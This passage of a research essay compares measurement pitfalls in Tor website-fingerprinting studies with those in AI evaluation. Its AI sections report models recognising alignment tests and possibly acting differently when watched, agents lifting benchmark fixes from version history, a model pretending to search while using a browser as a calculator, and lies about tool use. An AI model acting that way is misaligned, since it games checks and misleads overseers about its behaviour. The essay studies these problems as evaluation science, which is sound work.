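Shadbeh and colleagues have a good argument for a filter that removes more than 98 per cent of the remaining data. Many of the short circuits it removes were never used, or carried abusive traffic or a page that failed to load. Others may have carried very small pages, but the smallest monitored page took about 300 cells, so none of them could contain a complete visit to a monitored page. An attacker could also ignore these circuits.

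Keeping the short circuits would even have made the attack look better without improving it. If the classifier had correctly rejected all of them, the false-positive rate would have fallen from about 0.0034 to about 0.00002. Precision in use would have stayed the same, because the number of unmonitored circuits per monitored visit would have risen by the same factor. With the filter, though, the researchers' r of 10 means ten unmonitored circuits of at least 200 cells for each monitored visit, not ten circuits of any kind.

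The filter can make recall look higher than it would be in a real attack. Real users' visits to monitored pages can fail, stop early, or end at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. An attacker who ignores short circuits misses all of these visits. The test did not count them as misses, because the researchers also applied the filter to their own visits and had left out pages that repeatedly showed a CAPTCHA. If one attempted visit in ten ended before 200 cells, recall would fall from 0.922 to about 0.83.

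Jansen set a much higher minimum of 1,000 cells. Real users made the monitored visits in his test, so this filter also removed genuine visits to small pages and genuine visits that failed. His low scores therefore describe the larger and more successful page loads.

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) rejects minimum sizes altogether for a related problem, the classification of ordinary encrypted traffic. They argue that such filters change the task, for instance by removing all the small packets that only acknowledge receipt. This objection is strong when a classifier would have to label the small cases in real use, but weaker for an attacker, who can ignore them. A fair compromise would be to keep the filter but count every monitored visit it removes as a miss.

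AI evaluators face the same choice when a run crashes or exceeds its time limit. They can reasonably leave the run out if their own computer caused the problem. If the system would have crashed or timed out for a customer as well, the run should count as a failure.

### An omission in both training and test data

Cleaning only removes flaws that somebody has noticed. The control cells missing from the replayed traces of Jansen, Wails and Johnson were harder to notice. Their replay program, Retracer, reproduced only the cells that carry data and sent them all over a single connection. A real page load usually involves connections to several servers, and Tor uses control cells to open and close each one.

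To check the program, Jansen loaded pages through an entry relay and an exit relay that he ran himself, and recorded the same 31,680 visits at both ends. He compared the cell directions at each of 5,000 positions. On average, the untouched exit trace differed from the real entry trace at 147 positions, and the replayed trace differed from it at 175. His newer time-shifting method reduced the difference to 126.

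He also trained ten classifiers on real entry traces from another set of scripted visits, and tested them on exit traces. Deep Fingerprinting was right 88 per cent of the time on untouched traces, 81 per cent on replayed ones and 92 per cent on those converted by the new method. All ten did 2 to 19 points worse on the replayed traces than on the untouched ones.

In the earlier study of genuine traffic, the same cells were missing from both the training and the test traces. A random split can't expose an error that affects the whole dataset. Jansen could see the error only because he had real entry traces to compare with.

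Data that is unsuitable for a test can still be good enough to train on, as the replayed traces were. When Jansen tested on real entry traces, Deep Fingerprinting scored 83 per cent after training on replayed traces and 79 per cent after training on untouched exit traces. He had replayed each trace four times under different network loads, and that variety apparently more than made up for the missing cells.

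The same distinction applies to simulated customers. A developer might reasonably train an AI agent with a simulator whose customers are more patient and precise than real ones. But if the developer then tests the agent with the same simulator, the developer will not find out that the agent has learned to rely on that patience and precision.

### Shortcuts in encrypted traffic

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in a dataset but not in real use. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed ten common pitfalls, including relying on false correlations of this kind, using information that would not be available in practice, ignoring base rates, and testing only in the laboratory. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one.

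Zhao, Dettori and colleagues later found a particularly damaging example in classifiers for ordinary encrypted traffic. These classifiers used methods borrowed from language models and had reported accuracies of up to 98 per cent. In one task, the classifier has to identify which of 120 websites a single packet belongs to.

Most of the developers had divided the packets at random between training and test data, so packets from the same connection were in both. Every connection numbers its data from a random starting point, and the numbers rise gradually as data flow. Suppose one connection starts near 2.1 billion and another near 700 million. A test packet with a number slightly above 2.1 billion almost certainly belongs to the first connection. The training data contain other packets from that connection, labelled with the website's name, so the classifier can identify the website just by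 matching the numbers.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by keeping all the packets of a connection together, in either the training set or the test set. The five published models they tested then identified the website for only 28 to 44 per cent of packets. Each model had first learned general patterns from unlabelled traffic, as language models learn from text. When the researchers kept that part fixed and trained only the final classifying step, accuracy was between 2 and 30 per cent, so the models had learned little of general use. Their own model reached 77 per cent when fully trained, but a simple conventional method did as well or better.

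Tor researchers avoid this leak. They normally put each whole visit in either the training data or the test data. A classifier like Deep Fingerprinting also receives only the directions of the cells, which makes the task hard but removes many possible shortcuts, including matching connection numbers.

Other encrypted-traffic datasets revealed the answer more directly. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it often sends the site's name in readable form. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, point out that researchers often use this name to label the traffic and then fail to hide it from the classifier. The name generally appears within the first 700 bytes of a session, and many studies gave the classifier 784 or more. In one popular dataset for classifying encrypted traffic, 98.9 per cent of the sessions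 were not encrypted.

Experts can look for such clues by hand, but they may miss some. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, automated part of the search. Their program needs a large training set and a small labelled set from different conditions, such as a later date. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and find the five features it relies on most.
2. Remove each of the five in turn, retrain, and measure accuracy on the small set.
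3. Permanently drop the feature whose removal helps most, or harms least, and start again.

At the end, the program keeps the version that did best on the small set, and the researchers test it on a third set not used in the search. On a dataset of traffic sent through virtual private networks, a conventional classifier had an F1 of 88 per cent on data from the same period and 11 per cent on later data. Removing shortcuts raised the later score to 44 per cent, still only half the same-period score, so much of the original score had come from clues that did not last.

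The program also found a flaw that nobody had reported. In a dataset of traffic from mobile apps, every packet in a connection had the same checksum, a number that is supposed to change with the packet's contents. The recording computers had left the calculation to their network hardware, so the correct values were never saved. The checksum therefore identified the connection, and because the collectors had recorded one app after another, it also helped to identify the app.

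Even after a proper split by connection, the 120-website dataset contained shortcuts. A conventional classifier's F1 fell from 61 to 9.5 per cent when the researchers changed the internet addresses and timestamps in the final test data to imitate a move to another network. The best version without shortcuts reached 20.5 per cent. This test is somewhat circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they altered features they already suspected. Real recordings from a second network would be better evidence. The addresses can also be useful in some settings, since a company that classifies traffic on its own network may see the same ones for months.

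### Leaked answers and faulty graders

An AI model can take the same kind of shortcut if its training data contain the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason and partly because of the benchmark's faulty tests. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some of the tasks.

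The two faults made each other worse. When a test required a function name that the description never mentioned, a model trained on the original fix could supply the name from memory. On such tasks, a pass is better evidence of memorisation than of programming skill, and a newer model could improve on an older one's score just by having memorised more.

Splitting the data by connection fixed the equivalent flaw in traffic research, but AI evaluators can't do exactly the same. Traffic researchers choose their own training data, whereas an outside evaluator usually doesn't know what a language model was trained on, and the developer may not be able to find every copy or paraphrase of a public task. The closest substitute is to use tasks written after the model was trained. This excludes exact copies of the answer but not near-duplicates, because programmers often fix similar bugs in similar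 ways.

Answers can also leak during the test. A September 2025 report on SWE-bench's project page described how some agents found the solution in the version history of the code they were given. The code was from before the fix, but its history could still include later changes. This flaw is similar to leaving the website's name readable in encrypted traffic. Both are easy to correct once someone notices them, in this case by deleting the later history. The best way to notice the leak is to read what the agents did, because the final code may look like honest work.

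A faulty grader can raise a score even when no answer has leaked. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified had too few tests to catch some wrong solutions. They also found that τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, could count an empty response as a success, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of its airline tasks.

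The reason is that some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which is also what an agent leaves behind if it never starts. A good agent would earn the pass by reading the rules, refusing politely and leaving the database alone, but the grader can't distinguish it from a broken one. If an agent scored 50 per cent and its passes included all of these tasks, it would have succeeded on only 12 of every 62 tasks that required it to do something, or 19 per cent.

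Running an empty agent takes almost no effort, and evaluators should do it before they test a real one. They can also withhold an essential part of each task, such as the question or the file it refers to. If a system still scores well above chance, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else. Withholding part of a task is a cruder test than removing features one at a time, but it works on systems whose input has no fixed list of features. These checks won't detect every fault. A grader could reject empty work and still accept a plausible wrong answer, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers that passed.

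Faulty graders can also lower scores, as OpenAI's audit of overly strict tests showed. An evaluator who looks only for undeserved passes will correct errors in only one direction and may make the score less accurate, so the sample should also include failures.

### Automated browsers and evaluation awareness

Web servers can detect some automated browsers and send them different content. Earlier research had found systematic differences between the responses sent to real users and those sent to Selenium, the usual program for controlling a browser by script. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore ran a small script inside Tor Browser instead of using Selenium. They also exempted their own computers from their relay's protection against abuse, which might otherwise have slowed their rapid visits.

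If researchers keep blocked or altered pages in a dataset, the classifier learns to recognise warning pages that ordinary visitors may never see. Discarding those pages limits the dataset to sites that allow automated visits, which may exclude many sites. For one dataset that Jansen used, researchers had tried to load 1,000 random addresses with a Selenium-based tool and had to drop 506 because they failed or returned an error page. Some of these were probably dead links, and some sites block all Tor users, so it is unclear how many had detected the tool.

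An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it could break a rule without getting caught.

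Traffic classification has no full counterpart to this. A classifier may well pick up signs that a trace came from a script, but it can only use them to choose a label. A language model, however, can obey a rule or break it, and training may have taught it to do one in situations that look like tests and the other elsewhere. The websites that detect Selenium are a closer comparison, except that a researcher can open the same page by hand and see what an ordinary visitor gets.

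The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Whether suspicion matters depends on how often the model misbehaves with and without it, and on how often it suspects a test in real use. Let q be the share of cases in which it suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the others. Then

overall rate of misbehaviour = q × a + (1 − q) × b

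Suppose a is zero and b is 5 per cent. With q at 96 per cent, the model would misbehave in 0.2 per cent of test cases. If it suspected a test in only 10 per cent of real cases, the rate in use would be 4.5 per cent, more than twenty times as high. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of real cases too, the rate in use would also be 0.2 per cent, and the test would have been accurate. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work as well as during tests.

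They could try to estimate b from the test cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but at this level only about 40 out of 1,000 cases would remain. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Those 40 might also be the cases that gave the model the least reason to misbehave, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

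Making the test more realistic should help, as it did when Shadbeh and colleagues replaced Selenium. An evaluator can remove an obviously invented company name, or a file that seems to have been left as bait. But the traffic researchers knew which tool to avoid and could cut the same cells from every trace, while an evaluator may not know which detail made a model suspicious. If the model stops mentioning tests after a change, it may no longer suspect one, or it may only have stopped writing the suspicion down. One check is to give the model the same cases with and without an explicit statement that they are a test. If its behaviour changes, then believing it is being tested matters, but if it doesn't, the model may already have recognised both versions as tests.

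## Testing on records of real use

An evaluator can take test cases from records of real use instead of imitating it, but these records often lack the correct answer. A researcher knows which page their own script loaded, but the operator of an entry relay isn't told which page a user visited, and an AI company isn't told whether its model's answer to a user was right.

On Tor, the exit relay can show which website a user visited, but an attacker would record the traffic at the entry relay, so the correct answer and the traffic are in different places. An AI company already holds the whole conversation, recorded in the right place, but often nobody has worked out what the correct reply would have been.

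### How GTT23 protects Tor users

Jansen and colleagues collected the labelled exit traces in GTT23 without keeping a readable record of where people went. Their relays ignored 80 per cent of exit circuits in three of the 13 weeks and 98 per cent in the other ten, so even someone who definitely used one of these relays is unlikely to be in the dataset. The relays chose circuits at random, so GTT23 still reflects how often people visited each site and can supply base rates.

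The relays replaced every domain name with a hash, a string of fixed length computed from the name. The same name always gives the same string, so all traces of a site share a label. The researchers combined each name with a salt, a secret random value, before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of known domains and look for matches. All eight relays used the same salt. The researchers then destroyed it, so even they can't recompute the labels.

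The researchers also measured times only from the start of each circuit, and encrypted every record before saving it, with the key kept offline. Their institution's ethics board decided that the study didn't count as research on human subjects. The Tor Research Safety Board asked for more detail and preferred that the data go only to verified researchers who requested it. When the researchers announced their plan to the Tor community, the main response was that they should collect more data, which they declined to do.

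Some risk remains. Someone who recorded a user's connection at the time could try to match it to a trace in GTT23, but a match would give them only a scrambled label. To decode it, they would also need to find a visit in the dataset whose destination they already knew. Jansen and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely to work on a large scale.

Because of this protection, nobody can tell which sites are easy to recognise or warn the people who run them. Researchers also can't make scripted visits to the same sites and compare them with the real visits, which would show how much of the gap comes from the script. They can't record the sites again to see how out of date the traces are, either. Even if the labels were readable, they would identify only domains, not pages.

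### Moving a trace from the exit to the entry

Since the label is at the exit, Jansen estimates what the traffic there would have looked like at the entry. Like TraceMorph, his CellShift software shifts cells going to the user later, and cells from the user earlier, by the travel time over two links. It first measures the round-trip time, from when the exit confirms that it has connected to a site until the first data from the user's client arrives in reply.

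The short example trace from GTT23 shows the effect. The exit confirmed the connection at 12.07 seconds and received the first data at 13.42 seconds, a round trip of 1.35 seconds. One link takes a sixth of that, or 0.225 seconds, so each cell moves by 0.45 seconds:

| Cell | Direction | Time at the exit | Estimated time at the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to connect | +1 | 10.93 | 10.48 |
| Confirmation | −1 | 12.07 | 12.52 |
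| First data from the user | +1 | 13.42 | 12.97 |
| First data from the site | −1 | 13.42 | 13.87 |

The last two cells are almost simultaneous at the exit but 0.9 seconds apart at the entry. In a busier trace, the shifts also change the order of the cells.

Dividing by six is accurate only if all the links are equally slow. If the user's own link to the entry took half of the one-way time, the other two links would take 0.34 seconds together, and every estimate in the table would be off by about 0.11 seconds. This could happen often with real users on slow mobile connections.

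TraceMove, the part of the software that produces test data, converts each trace using that trace's own measured delays. On the scripted visits that Jansen had recorded at both ends, TraceMove's traces were closer to the real entry traces than the unconverted ones were, and Retracer's simulated replays were the furthest away. This order was the same on all six distance measures he tried. But the results varied widely between visits, and every visit used the same client, entry relay and exit relay, so only the middle relay changed.

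His classifier tests used visits recorded separately at each end. These are the accuracies of seven of the ten classifiers, all trained on real entry traces:

| Classifier | Unconverted exit traces | Retracer | TraceMove |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetCLR | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| Triplet Fingerprinting | 90% | 85% | 93% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 88% | 81% | 92% |
| Var-CNN | 89% | 83% | 92% |
| Tik-Tok | 87% | 73% | 91% |
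| Robust Fingerprinting | 56% | 52% | 61% |
| ARES | 32% | 25% | 36% |

Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of realism, because a conversion that made sites easier to tell apart would also raise accuracy. The distances don't have this weakness, and both tests lead to the same conclusion.

TraceMove also requires far less computation. Retracer took 30 hours on 36 processor cores to replay 115,000 traces, and TraceMove converted the same number in 40 seconds on one core. TraceMove converted all of GTT23 in 27 minutes.

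Jansen could check the conversion only on scripted visits and had to assume it also worked on genuine ones. That assumption seems reasonable, since the delay between two relays depends mainly on their locations and how busy they are, and hardly at all on who is browsing.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A company that is about to release an AI model can do something similar with its old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, building on an approach its researchers first published in 2025. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. It then counts how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses these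 counts to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can then check the forecast against the model's real conversations.

The replay stops after one reply because the user's next message responded to the old model's reply. Traffic researchers don't have this problem, since moving the recording point doesn't change what the user did. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

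OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time.

On the changes that both methods could predict, OpenAI's usual tests for banned content got the direction right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the replay. Those tests also consist of real users' messages, but OpenAI
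 had picked ones that earlier models handled badly, which made the sample unrepresentative. OpenAI itself warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

The replay did less well against a very simple forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had also improved their method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

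The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the requests were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up, and without those errors the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This check has the same purpose as Jansen's recording of one visit at both ends, and any company with conversation logs could run it.

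Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may read and change files hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses instead. A judge model then tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and it may miss oddities in its own output that a person would notice.

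### Who decides that a reply was wrong

GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, graded both the replies in the forecasts and the real replies after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of the lies about tools in both sets, the forecast rate can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. The control cells missing from Retracer's output went unnoticed for much the same reason.

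False alarms do more harm when misbehaviour is rare. The rate that a grader reports is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and that the grader catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 109 replies. If the number of bad replies doubles, it will flag about 118, an increase of only 8 per cent. People can correct for false alarms by reading the flagged replies. Finding the bad replies that the grader missed is much more work, because they are among the nearly 100,000 it did not flag.

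Users are another possible source of the answer, but their ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be pleased with a wrong answer or annoyed by a proper refusal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, instead had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Mood is therefore useful for finding failures but not for counting them, because if 1 per cent of other conversations contained a breach, about 98 per cent of the flagged ones would still contain none.

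In one of Sheahan's cases, a user ran a spreadsheet macro that the model had written, then came back to report that it had deleted all their data. The request had been ambiguous, and the mistake became apparent only when the code ran. An outcome like this is much better evidence than a grader's opinion, and is the nearest thing in a conversation to the domain name at a Tor exit. But most outcomes happen after the user has left, and nobody tells the chatbot whether a patient recovered or a contract held up.

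### Counting what people ask for

An evaluator can measure base rates, or the share of each kind of task, from users' requests alone, without knowing the correct answers. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system for studying what people ask for, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. A model reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar answers, describes each group, and drops groups with too few conversations or users. Researchers can see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves.

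Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 0.51 per cent of conversations were about elections or voting, 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002 per cent broke the company's election rules. At that last rate, there would be about 50,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A developer could use this ratio to calculate the precision of a misuse classifier.

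This ratio is rough, however. If the whole sample was American, 0.002 per cent is only five conversations, so the true ratio could be anywhere between about 20,000 and 150,000 through chance alone. A model also labelled the conversations, and one false alarm in every 50,000 could produce all five.

Labelling errors are hard to find when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations under this restriction. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, so the results exaggerate how often things go wrong. The company withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the question's wording had produced misleading groups.

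The teams had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude's users, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Jansen also had to check his method on substitute data, but the delays he was estimating probably differ less between scripts and people than the requests do between WildChat and Claude. METR had a better check for one of its measures. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

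Privacy experts disagree about how safe the counts are. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the three studies' results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the system on invented medical conversations and found that it can leak private details despite its layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system. *Urania* (2025) proposes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the results. This guarantee normally requires adding random noise, which could easily obscure a count of five.

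### What outsiders can use

WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people who got free use of ChatGPT's models in return. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three newer models. Forecasts based on these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave less in 64 per cent of cases, where guessing would be right half the time.

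That is useful for conversations that are two years out of date, but some errors were much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11. The errors were far larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. WildChat is of little use for predicting these, since two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

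Outsiders can use WildChat to compare companies, which no company can do with its private logs. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found fault with their replies. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented situations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.93. So tests in invented situations can rank models much as tests on real conversations do, though Sheahan and Carroll suspect both tests may partly measure general quality.

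Verified researchers can get the individual traces in GTT23, but Anthropic's three partners received only group descriptions and counts, and OpenAI publishes only overall rates. The companies could copy GTT23's random sampling and controlled release, but not its hashing. A trace is still useful without its domain name because the pattern of cells remains, whereas the words of a conversation are both the evidence and the private part. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that removing names is not enough, since distinctive language can identify the writer.

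The companies' samples also left out some groups of users, whereas the Tor relays used for GTT23 sampled everyone who passed through. Both companies excluded business customers and anyone using the models through a developer interface, so their figures are a poor guide to the work a company would give an AI system it bought. OpenAI also excluded users who had not allowed it to use their conversations to improve its models.

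Outside researchers can ask people directly for their conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used ChatGPT histories that paid participants donated after giving informed consent. Donors may not represent other users, which was also one of the objections to using volunteers for GTT23. But researchers who can contact the donors can ask them months later whether the advice turned out to be right, information that the company's own logs lack.

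## When a realistic test understates what a system can do

Records of real use make the test cases realistic, but the researchers may still have prepared the system poorly for them. If an attacker could have trained a better classifier than the one the researchers tested, a low score on real traffic underestimates the danger. The groups that have tested classifiers on real Tor users disagree mainly about whether an attacker could have done so.

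### The choice of training data

Cherubin and colleagues trained their classifier at an exit relay, which can read the domain name of each visit but not the page. Shadbeh and colleagues call this "an unnecessary handicap". An attacker could instead load the target pages with a script, record the traffic at an entry relay and label every trace with its exact page. At the exit, all the pages of a domain share one label, and the training data may contain no visits to the page the attacker wants to detect.

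Shadbeh and colleagues suspect three causes for the earlier low scores:

- Vantage point: the classifier learned from exit traces but had to label entry traces.
- Labels: a domain may cover a great many pages, which makes it harder to learn than a single page.
- Training examples: some sites had as few as ten traces.

Because Cherubin and colleagues kept none of the original data, Shadbeh and colleagues can't test these explanations on it. They turn instead to the 2024 study in which Jansen and colleagues replayed exit traces through a simulated network to imitate the entry position. The median F1 was still only 0.35, so Shadbeh and colleagues infer that the vantage point was not the main problem. That leaves the labels and the shortage of examples, which would make each other worse, since a page that attracts few of a domain's visits may hardly appear in a small training set.

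The inference about the vantage point is weaker than it looks, because the replay corrected very little. When Jansen later trained Deep Fingerprinting on replayed traces from 100 popular sites, it identified 46 per cent of genuine visits, the same share as after training on unmodified exit traces. His newer method, which shifts the cells and varies the delays, raised this to 70 per cent, so the vantage point and network delays did matter.

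But they can't account for the whole gap. Neither can a shortage of examples, since Jansen had 800 training traces per site. Domain labels remain a plausible cause, but they may not reduce accuracy much. In Mitseva and Panchenko's scripted tests, classifiers trained on many pages of each site usually recognised the site even from pages they had never seen.

The list of three causes omits a fourth possibility, that people's visits are harder to classify than scripted ones. Shadbeh and colleagues had little reason to consider it because they thought Cherubin's monitored test visits were scripted, but in the main experiment those visits were genuine. Real browsing includes interrupted loads and other irregularities that better labels would not remove.

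### Free preparation, realistic test

Jansen partly accepts the argument about handicaps. He thinks an attacker may train on any data, provided that the test traces are realistic. He objects to testing on scripted visits because they make the task too easy. He would use them to compare classifiers or to study an attack on particular targets, but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed. Jansen and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,500 classifiers on GTT23 and concluded that studies using only scripted data may broadly overestimate performance.

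Shadbeh and colleagues acknowledge that their monitored visits are scripted, but argue that this matters less on Tor than elsewhere. Whether a person or a script requests a page, the browser handles the rest of the loading. Tor Browser deletes its cookies when it closes and gives all users similar settings. A site that adapts its pages to the visitor's location uses the exit relay's address. Scripted data is weaker for pages that change with each visitor, but the researchers point out that without cookies people usually have to pass through a fixed login page, which an attacker can monitor. They also expect the most sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, to be mostly static.

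This is a good argument about the first page someone opens, but the researchers admit that it doesn't cover interrupted loads or second tabs. Other evidence suggests that such habits matter. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025), classifiers did significantly worse when trained and tested on human browsing than on scripted browsing. They did worse still on a person whose browsing was not in the training data, with Var-CNN's accuracy falling from 75.6 to 46.8 per cent. An attacker usually has no labelled traffic from the target, so the lower figure is more relevant.

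Nobody has properly tested the attacker that Shadbeh and colleagues have in mind, one who trains on plenty of scripted visits and then faces real people visiting the monitored pages. Cherubin and colleagues came closest, but they trained their classifier on only ten scripted loads of each address, and it did badly. In tests by Shadbeh and colleagues, Deep Fingerprinting exceeded 75 per cent recall on about 48 per cent of the pages with fewer than 20 training traces. With 60, it did so on more than 91 per cent. The classifier that Cherubin and colleagues trained might therefore have done much better with a larger crawl.

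The low scores on GTT23 show what an attacker who trains at exit relays could achieve with current methods. An attacker with better training data might do better, but researchers can't test this with GTT23 because its scrambled domain names prevent anyone from crawling the same sites.

### Sites that are easy to recognise

The two sides also consider different attackers. Jansen studies an attacker who watches Tor users in general and wants to detect as many visits as possible, so typical performance is the right measure. Someone who runs a site for whistleblowers has to worry about an attacker interested only in that site.

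An average is a poor guide to that risk. In *How Unique is Your .onion?*, Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues (2017) tested three classifiers on 482 onion services, which are sites that people can reach only through Tor. They used traces recorded while a script loaded each site's home page. Average accuracy was about 80 per cent, but the classifiers recognised 47 per cent of the sites more than 95 per cent of the time and 16 per cent of the sites less than half the time.

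Much of this variation comes from the sites themselves. All three classifiers misidentified 31 per cent of the visits that at least one of them got wrong. Large sites were consistently easy to recognise, and the hardest were small sites that changed a lot between visits. When a classifier was wrong, it usually mistook the site for one of similar size. This is useful to people who run onion services, since they can change the size and design of their pages.

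Overdorf and colleagues used a closed world, which favours the attacker, because they wanted to assess the danger from the defender's side. A closed world is easier to justify for onion services than for the whole web. Earlier research had found that an attacker can tell onion traffic from other Tor traffic, and one scan found only about 4,400 onion services, few enough for an attacker to list. But the classifiers had to distinguish only 482 sites, and some that were easy to identify might have looked less distinctive among 4,400.

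Cherubin and colleagues agree that the choice of sites matters a great deal. They expect attackers who monitor websites indiscriminately to fail, but think that one who focuses on a single site and a particular browser set-up may succeed. The danger is that a sensitive site may happen to be easy to recognise, even though such an attacker doesn't choose it for that reason.

Looking for the easiest sites can also exaggerate the danger, because some sites will score well by luck. Jansen reported 380 classifiers for each training method. If they all had a true recall of 50 per cent and he tested each on 30 visits to its site, the best would probably score about 77 per cent. Researchers should test a site again on new visits before calling it easy to recognise.

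### Information from outside the trace

A classifier with too many false alarms may still be useful to an attacker who can check its reports against other information. *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* (Pulls and Dahlberg, 2020) defines a website oracle as any source that reveals whether anyone visited a particular site over Tor at a particular time. Possible sources include the records of domain-name lookups, online advertising systems and the site's own access logs, none of which identifies the visitor.

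If the classifier reports that a target visited a certain site at 14:03, and the oracle shows that nobody on Tor visited it around then, the attacker can discard the report. A false alarm survives only if somebody else happened to visit the site at the same time. If that happens with probability p, and the classifier's errors have nothing to do with other people's visits, the false-positive rate f falls to

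f × p

The oracle can greatly increase precision. At the threshold behind their headline result, Shadbeh and colleagues had a recall of 0.922 and a false-positive rate of about 0.0034. With 10,000 unmonitored visits for every monitored one, only about 3 per cent of the reports would be correct. If p were 1 in 1,000 and the oracle never made a mistake, about 96 per cent would be correct, even though the classifier itself would be no better at reading traces.

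Pulls and Dahlberg simulated oracles using measurements of Tor traffic from 2018. For websites ranked around 10,000th in popularity, they found about one false alarm per million classified traces, and far fewer for less popular sites. An oracle helps little with very popular sites, because somebody is nearly always visiting them. It would therefore have improved precision little in Jansen's open-world test, which used the 200 most visited sites. Oracles help most with obscure sites, where the base-rate objection is otherwise strongest.

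An oracle can't recover a visit that the classifier missed. Pulls and Dahlberg therefore argue that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the attacker has an oracle and measure how much the defence reduces recall. They compare this with cryptography, where designers test a cipher against an attacker who can have messages of their choice encrypted or decrypted. A cipher that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a weaker one.

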